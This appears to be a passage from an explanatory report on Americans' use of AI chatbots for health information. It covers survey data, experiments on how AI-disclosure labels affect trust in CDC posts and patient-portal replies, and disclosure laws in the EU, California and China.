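| October 2025 | 5,111 | At least sometimes gets health information from chatbots | 22% | Fierce Healthcare |
| October to December 2025 | More than 5,500 | Uses AI for physical or mental health information | About 25% | HealthDay |
| February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Sought health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% | KFF |
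| May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% | KFF |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% | Kikuchi and colleagues |

The questions differ, so the rows do not form a clean trend. KFF's monthly figure, however, can be compared with its June 2024 figure of 17%.

These surveys probably also undercount exposure. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so people can read generated health text without choosing to use AI. Yun and Bickmore's search-engine users may have done this too.

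People's opinions of the quality of AI health information depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Pew's June survey, 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. Healthcare Dive reports that when Pew asked about accuracy the previous October, only 18% rated chatbots extremely or very accurate, though nearly half found them very convenient. TUN's *Survey Reveals Growing Trust in AI-Generated Health Information Among Americans* describes an April 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of more than 1,600 adults, in which a majority considered AI-generated health information reliable. A person can hold all three views at once, because a quick answer that makes a lab report readable is helpful even to someone who would not rely on it heavily.

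People also ask AI about health for reasons other than its credibility. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said wanting quick information was a major reason, while 18% said the same of believing that AI was as reliable as a health care provider. About one in five said not being able to afford a provider was a major reason, and 36% cited feeling more comfortable looking things up privately. Label experiments usually compare AI with a doctor or nurse, but for someone with no doctor to ask, the alternative may be a web search or nothing. A chatbot can still be the highest-ranked source available to that person, even if it ranks below a doctor.

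### Can a chatbot earn a reputation?

KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. This 51-point gap is far larger than any effect a label has produced in an experiment. One possible explanation is that experience builds trust. A person who has asked a chatbot about thyroid medication every few weeks for a year can draw on that experience, whereas a participant who reads "written by AI" under one paragraph has to rely on a general idea of machines. If so, label experiments measure the credibility of an unfamiliar source.

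The surveys cannot establish this, because people who already trusted AI were more likely to try it. Pew found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use got health information from chatbots, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Following the same people over time, starting before they first asked a chatbot about health, would help separate the two explanations.

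People may also be starting to use AI for health information faster than AI tools can build reputations. NORC's *AI Changing How Americans Access Health Information* estimated that about a quarter of adults used it this way in 2025. A year later, NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reported that the largest increases were among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users. Many people who read AI health text may still be judging a source they barely know.

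Even where experience does build trust, that trust follows accuracy only if people find out when they were given a wrong answer. A small calculation shows how much this matters. The chance that a user never catches a chatbot in an error is:

chance of a spotless record = (1 − error rate × share of errors noticed) ^ number of questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 questions and would notice one in five of its errors. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that they notice no errors is 67%. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is 96%. Two-thirds of the people using the much worse chatbot would therefore have the same experience as nearly everyone using the better one. If users noticed four in five errors, only 19% of those using the worse chatbot would notice none.

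How often users notice errors is unknown. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor, which gave them some chance of discovering an error. But they may not have mentioned what the chatbot said. In Annenberg data reported by Medical Economics, only 12% of people said they always or often discuss online health information with their physician, and nearly half said they rarely or never do.

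Frequent users are also more confident in their own judgement. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of those who used it less or never. They may have learned from practice. But Shekar's participants were as confident in their wrong guesses about authorship as in their right ones, and guessing who wrote an answer is probably easier to learn than judging whether it is true. KFF has also reported that people who use social media or AI at least weekly for health information are more likely to believe vaccine myths. That finding combines social media with AI, and people who already believe the myths may look for sources outside the health system, so it does not show that chatbots caused the beliefs. It does give some reason to doubt that heavy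 users are the most discerning.

The errors people notice are also an unrepresentative sample. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pharmacy's opening hours learns by evening whether it was right, but someone who asks whether to stop taking a blood pressure tablet may never find out. People can therefore come to trust a chatbot because it gets opening hours right, and then trust its advice about blood pressure for the same reason.

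## What happens when a health organisation says, or hides, that it used AI?

Labelling a health post as AI-generated makes it slightly less believable. An organisation that hides its use of AI avoids this loss of credibility, but people trust it less if they find out. Most label experiments could not measure this risk, because they asked readers about the text or its author rather than the organisation, and ended before any hidden use of AI could be revealed.

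### Four CDC posts and a news report

Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested both choices on 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Each participant saw four real posts from the CDC's Instagram account, about melanoma, strep throat, the safe use of antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had made any of them. Differences between groups therefore came from what participants learned about AI, since the posts themselves were the same. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions:

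- The posts did not mention AI.
- A badge and a line in the caption denied that AI had made them.
- The badge and caption credited AI with editing them.
- The badge and caption credited AI with generating them.
- The posts did not mention AI, but after the last one a notice described recent news reports that the CDC had used generative AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

After each post, participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was, answered two multiple-choice questions about its content, and could click a link for more information. They rated the CDC only at the end. Participants who learned about the AI late had already judged the posts, so their answers show only how learning this changed their view of the CDC.

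| Outcome | AI label on the posts, compared with no AI label | News of hidden AI use, compared with no such news |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the posts (1 to 7) | −0.18 | Rated before the news |
| Trustworthiness of the CDC (1 to 7) | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.51 |
| Transparency of the CDC (1 to 7) | +0.11 (not significant) | Lower than with a label (P = 0.002) |
| Odds of answering a question correctly | 17% lower | Answered before the news |
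| Clicks for more information | No detectable difference | Clicked before the news |

The drop of 0.18 in message credibility is a d of about 0.2, similar to the penalties in the German experiments on flu and nutrition texts. Trust was 0.50 points lower after late exposure than with an early label, a d of about 0.35. Disclosing AI use up front did not clearly make the CDC seem more transparent than saying nothing, but it avoided the loss of trust that came with exposure.

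Posts that denied AI use were no more credible than posts that didn't mention AI (P = 0.23). Long and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not suspect AI in professional-looking posts. Suspicion may depend on the material, since many people who read unlabeled policy arguments in Gallegos's experiment thought AI had written them.

### Did the early label hurt the CDC?

Long and colleagues predicted that disclosure would make the CDC seem less trustworthy and less expert, and they report that the data supported both predictions. But they later conclude that early disclosure had no effect on the source's credibility, which appears to contradict those results.

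Their regression tables explain the difference. The test of the prediction combined everyone who learned about AI at any point, which means two groups with a label on the posts and one group that learned from the news. If the three groups were about equal in size, the combined effect on trustworthiness is an average:

combined effect = [2 × (−0.01) + (−0.51)] / 3 = −0.18

This matches the published figure, so nearly all of the reported harm to the CDC's trustworthiness came from people who learned that the agency had hidden its use of AI.

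Perceived expertise fell by 0.19 in the same combined test, but the researchers did not split that figure by timing. The conclusion that early disclosure does not harm the source is therefore well supported for trustworthiness but untested for expertise. Even for trustworthiness, the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.17 to a gain of 0.15, so a small loss remains possible.

*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 997 people. A byline that credited AI, alone or with a human, made no significant difference to credibility, but people found both the content and the source less credible when they learned later that AI use had been concealed. However, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less for disclosing AI use, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. In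 the experiment by Reis and colleagues, family doctors also seemed less trustworthy when their advertisements mentioned AI. These results may differ because a large agency has a reputation that a label barely changes, while people know little else about a stranger who admits to using AI. No experiment has tested this by comparing an agency with an individual.

The late notice also told participants, all at once, that the CDC had used AI, that it had chosen to hide this, and that journalists had caught it. Any of these could explain the loss of trust, and an agency caught hiding something unrelated to AI might have lost as much. No group saw the CDC volunteer the information a week later, which might have reduced trust less. Participants also rated the agency minutes after the notice, while the news was fresh.

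### What "17% less information" means

Long and colleagues write that people who saw an AI label knew 17% less of the posts' content, but the actual loss was much smaller. The 17% is a drop in the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. It comes from a logistic regression in which the label's coefficient was −0.19 on the log-odds scale, and e^(−0.19) is 0.83.

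Participants answered 6.32 of the 8 questions correctly on average, or 79%. Starting from there:

odds without the label = 0.79 / 0.21 = 3.76

odds with the label = 3.76 × 0.83 = 3.12

share correct with the label = 3.12 / (1 + 3.12) = 76%

The label lowered the share by about 3 percentage points, or about a quarter of a question out of eight, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 6 points. For the model's typical person and question, the share starts at about 88% and falls by closer to 2 points.

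A loss of about 3 points is similar to the 2.5-point gap between trusted and distrusted sources in Hovland and Weiss's quiz, which they treated as no difference. Long and colleagues could detect a gap that small because they had 12,000 answers. If the result holds up, it matters mostly for messages that reach many people. If a million people read a post about melanoma, 30,000 fewer would be able to recall a particular warning sign.

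The badge itself probably did not distract people, because the badge denying AI use looked the same and had no such effect. Readers may have paid less attention to a post once they thought a machine had made it, but the experiment did not measure attention.

### Replies to patients' messages

A doctor who uses AI to answer a patient must also choose whether to say so. Clinicians now receive large numbers of messages through online patient portals, and health systems have begun to offer them AI-written drafts. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, studied how patients feel about these drafts. In late 2023 they surveyed members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 of 2,511 responded.

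Participants read a patient's message and a reply. The message asked for a routine refill, described a side effect, or concerned a scan showing a possible cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 wrote the reply, and physicians minimally edited the AI's versions. The reply came with a note crediting it to AI or to a human, or with no note. The researchers varied the author and the note independently, so some notes were false.

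On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the physicians', found them 0.28 points more useful and felt 0.43 points more cared for. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. A note crediting AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a note crediting a human, and by 0.09 points compared with no note.

The paper's summary could lead a reader to think that patients prefer a doctor's reply once they know which is which. But the 0.13 is the effect of the note averaged over both kinds of reply. The author and the note did not interact detectably, so their effects can be added:

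AI's reply with an AI note, compared with a physician's reply with no note = 0.30 − 0.09 = +0.21

On these estimates, a patient who knows that AI drafted the reply would still be slightly more satisfied than one who gets a physician's own reply. The same pattern appeared when Ruben and colleagues varied who wrote a message separately from who was named as its writer. Satisfaction was also high, with 78% of people satisfied when the note credited AI, 82% when it credited a human and 81% when there was no note.

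The note's effect did not detectably differ with the seriousness of the message, though Cavalier and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. The respondents were also volunteers, mostly well-educated and older, who judged replies to someone else's hypothetical problem.

### Does the wording of the label matter?

Experiments on how to word an AI disclosure have produced conflicting results. Long and colleagues found no significant difference between "edited by AI" and "generated by AI". The penalty for "edited" was slightly larger (0.20 points against 0.16), although editing is a smaller role for AI than generating.

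*Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), by Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger, found large differences between labels on news. The researchers showed 415 American adults a short article about a fashion trend, presented as either a Reuters story or a marketing company's blog post. A label by the headline described the article as AI-influenced, AI-assisted or AI-generated.

| Label | Message credibility (1 to 7) |
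|---|---|
| AI-influenced | 5.03 |
| AI-assisted | 4.41 |
| AI-generated | 3.85 |

The gap between "influenced" and "generated" is roughly d = 0.8, far larger than the effect of any label in the health experiments. The label did not significantly affect source credibility (P = 0.20), and Reuters was more credible than the blog whatever the label.

A footnote in the fashion article probably explains much of the disagreement with Long's result. It explained all three terms to every reader, so they could tell that "generated" was the strongest. Participants in the CDC experiment saw one term with no explanation, and they may have learned little from "edited by AI" beyond the fact that AI was involved. This fits Altay and Gilardi's finding that the penalty disappeared when readers learned that AI had played a limited role. The fashion experiment also excluded 85 people who misremembered the label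 or the type of article, which probably exaggerates the effect of the wording. It had no unlabeled group, so it cannot show whether "AI-influenced" carries a penalty compared with no label.

Giving a reason for using AI may also help. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, Li and Lu found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the organization said it had used them to protect privacy than when it cited lower costs or gave a plain disclaimer. The images still reduced trust in the organization compared with photographs. A clinic that illustrates a page on HIV with an AI-generated patient could truthfully say it did so to protect privacy.

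The Duke researchers also asked people to rank five possible disclosures. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Cavalier and colleagues read this as a preference for brevity, and their health system is adopting the sentence. But it also leaves out the words "artificial intelligence" and names the doctor as the writer, when a model may have written nearly all of the reply. People may have liked it because it discloses less. The researchers did not test how people understood the sentence or how satisfied they were with a reply that included it.

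### What the law requires

In some places, the law now limits organizations' choice about disclosure. The main European rules are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in July postponed other parts of the Act but did not change that date. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

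Four duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act apply to health communication. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Organizations must disclose their use of AI when they make deepfakes with it or publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest.

In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) counts public health as a matter of public interest. Its examples include a lifestyle website's article, partly rewritten by AI, that compares diets for a disease in middle-aged women. The duty to disclose AI use does not cover private correspondence or chatbot answers that only the user can see. Readers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, at the latest when they first see the text, so an organization cannot comply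 by admitting to AI use afterwards.

The duty to label text does not apply if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include checking the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The public must also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

If the county health department in the measles example were in an EU country, it could publish the post without mentioning AI, provided the nurse had checked every claim and the department took responsibility. If the communications officer then asked the chatbot to rewrite the approved text in a friendlier tone, the new version would count as AI-generated under the Commission's guidelines, and the exception would not apply until someone reviewed the text again.

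This exception covers only text. Footage of an invented person can count as a deepfake if such a person could plausibly exist and the audience might take the footage as authentic. A lifelike video of an invented nurse would therefore probably need a label even if doctors had approved the script.

California's AB 3030 covers the private messages that Europe's rule on published text leaves out. Since 1 January 2025, the law has required health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when they use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*, a law firm's guide. They must include a disclaimer and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the start of an email, throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message, according to Fox Rothschild's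 *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024). The Medical Board of California (2024) or its osteopathic counterpart has jurisdiction over violations by physicians.

California does not require the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, so a reply like those in the Duke study would not need one after a doctor's review. According to a commentary on LexBlog, this review could become a formality and give patients a false sense of security. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the AI drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. A busy doctor who approved drafts without editing them would formally qualify for the exemption while skipping the work that justifies it.

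China's labeling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require labels that users can notice, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the company providing the AI service. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and add a notice when content is AI-generated or appears to be. The rules contain no general exemption for text that a person has reviewed.

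These laws make different layers of the source visible to the audience.

| Rule | What people can see | Layer it reveals | Layer it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, unreviewed text on public matters | A note that AI generated the text | The technology | The person who wrote the prompt |
| EU, reviewed text on public matters | Who holds editorial responsibility | The gatekeeper | The technology |
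| California, unreviewed clinical message | A disclaimer and a way to reach a human | The technology | The company behind the model |
| California, reviewed clinical message | Whatever the clinic chooses to show | None by law | The technology |
| China, generated content | A visible label, plus metadata that names the provider | The technology and, for anyone who inspects the file, the company | The person who checked the text |

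The rules in Europe and California accept human review in place of telling people that AI was used. This approach gives more weight to the people who vouch for a text than to the software that drafted it, which is close to the idea of the model as a tool. China's rules require disclosure of AI use no matter who has checked the text. No law in the table requires an organization to tell readers that a nurse checked an AI draft, although that may be the most useful fact for a worried parent.

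### The dispute over candor

People who favor disclosure start from the patient's right to know. Cavalier and colleagues argue that the source of medical information is relevant to a patient's care, and that clinicians already hold more power than patients and should not add to it by hiding information. Several ethicists they cite go further and argue that respect for autonomy requires disclosure, regardless of its effect on patient satisfaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* add the practical aim of helping people "calibrate their trust" in AI.

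The Duke results provide another argument for disclosure. The AI drafts had their largest advantage in how cared for people felt. A patient who reads a warm, detailed reply will probably assume that the doctor spent ten minutes on it, when the doctor may have spent one. Even if every fact in the reply is right, the patient is then mistaken about the doctor's goodwill. Someone defending non-disclosure could answer that a doctor who carefully reads and corrects a draft is also showing care, and that patients never expected doctors to type every letter themselves.

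The main argument against labels is that they can make accurate advice less effective without helping readers judge whether it is accurate. In Long's experiment, a label made sound advice from the CDC less believable and a little harder to remember. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found that a label lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones. A short label may also mislead readers who take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, cited by Cavalier and colleagues, argues that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while a full explanation of the technology may overwhelm them.

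Toff and Simon, who study journalism, describe the conflict as a dilemma, because the honesty that audiences ask for makes them trust the news less. Long's estimates allow a rough calculation of when concealment is worse for trust in a health agency:

expected loss of trust from hiding AI = chance of exposure × 0.51

An early label lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by an estimated 0.01 points, so hiding AI use would be worse on average if the chance of exposure were more than about 2%. If an early label lowers trustworthiness by 0.17 points, the most that the margin of error allows, the threshold rises to 33%. An agency that publishes constantly could exceed either threshold. If each post had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to exposure, the chance of at least one exposure after 500 posts would be 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%.

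The calculation covers only trust in the agency. The agency also has to consider that a label slightly reduces each post's credibility and how much readers learn from it. This loss is hard to compare with the damage from a scandal, which is unlikely at any given moment but could weaken everything the agency publishes afterwards, including its advice in the next epidemic. Someone who thinks patients have a right to know would also reject the calculation, because on that view hiding AI use is wrong even if nobody ever finds out.

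Long and colleagues suggest that health communicators avoid AI unless its benefits, such as speed or personalization, outweigh the drawbacks. That advice is more cautious than it needs to be, given their results. A drop of 0.18 points on posts that averaged more than 6 out of 7 is worth accepting if AI lets a small department publish in six languages instead of one. Cavalier and colleagues found a similarly small negative effect, but they would keep using AI and tell patients about it in simple terms. They also consider letting each patient choose whether to be informed, which they find ethically reasonable but hard to carry out.

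The hardest case may be an organization that legally says nothing about using AI. Under the European exception, a health department can publish an AI draft without a label after a qualified nurse checks it. A newspaper could later report that AI had written the department's vaccine advice. Readers might not mind because a nurse had checked it, or they might react as Long's participants did to the news about the CDC. His experiment can't settle this, because participants read that the agency had deliberately hidden its use of AI and read nothing about human review.
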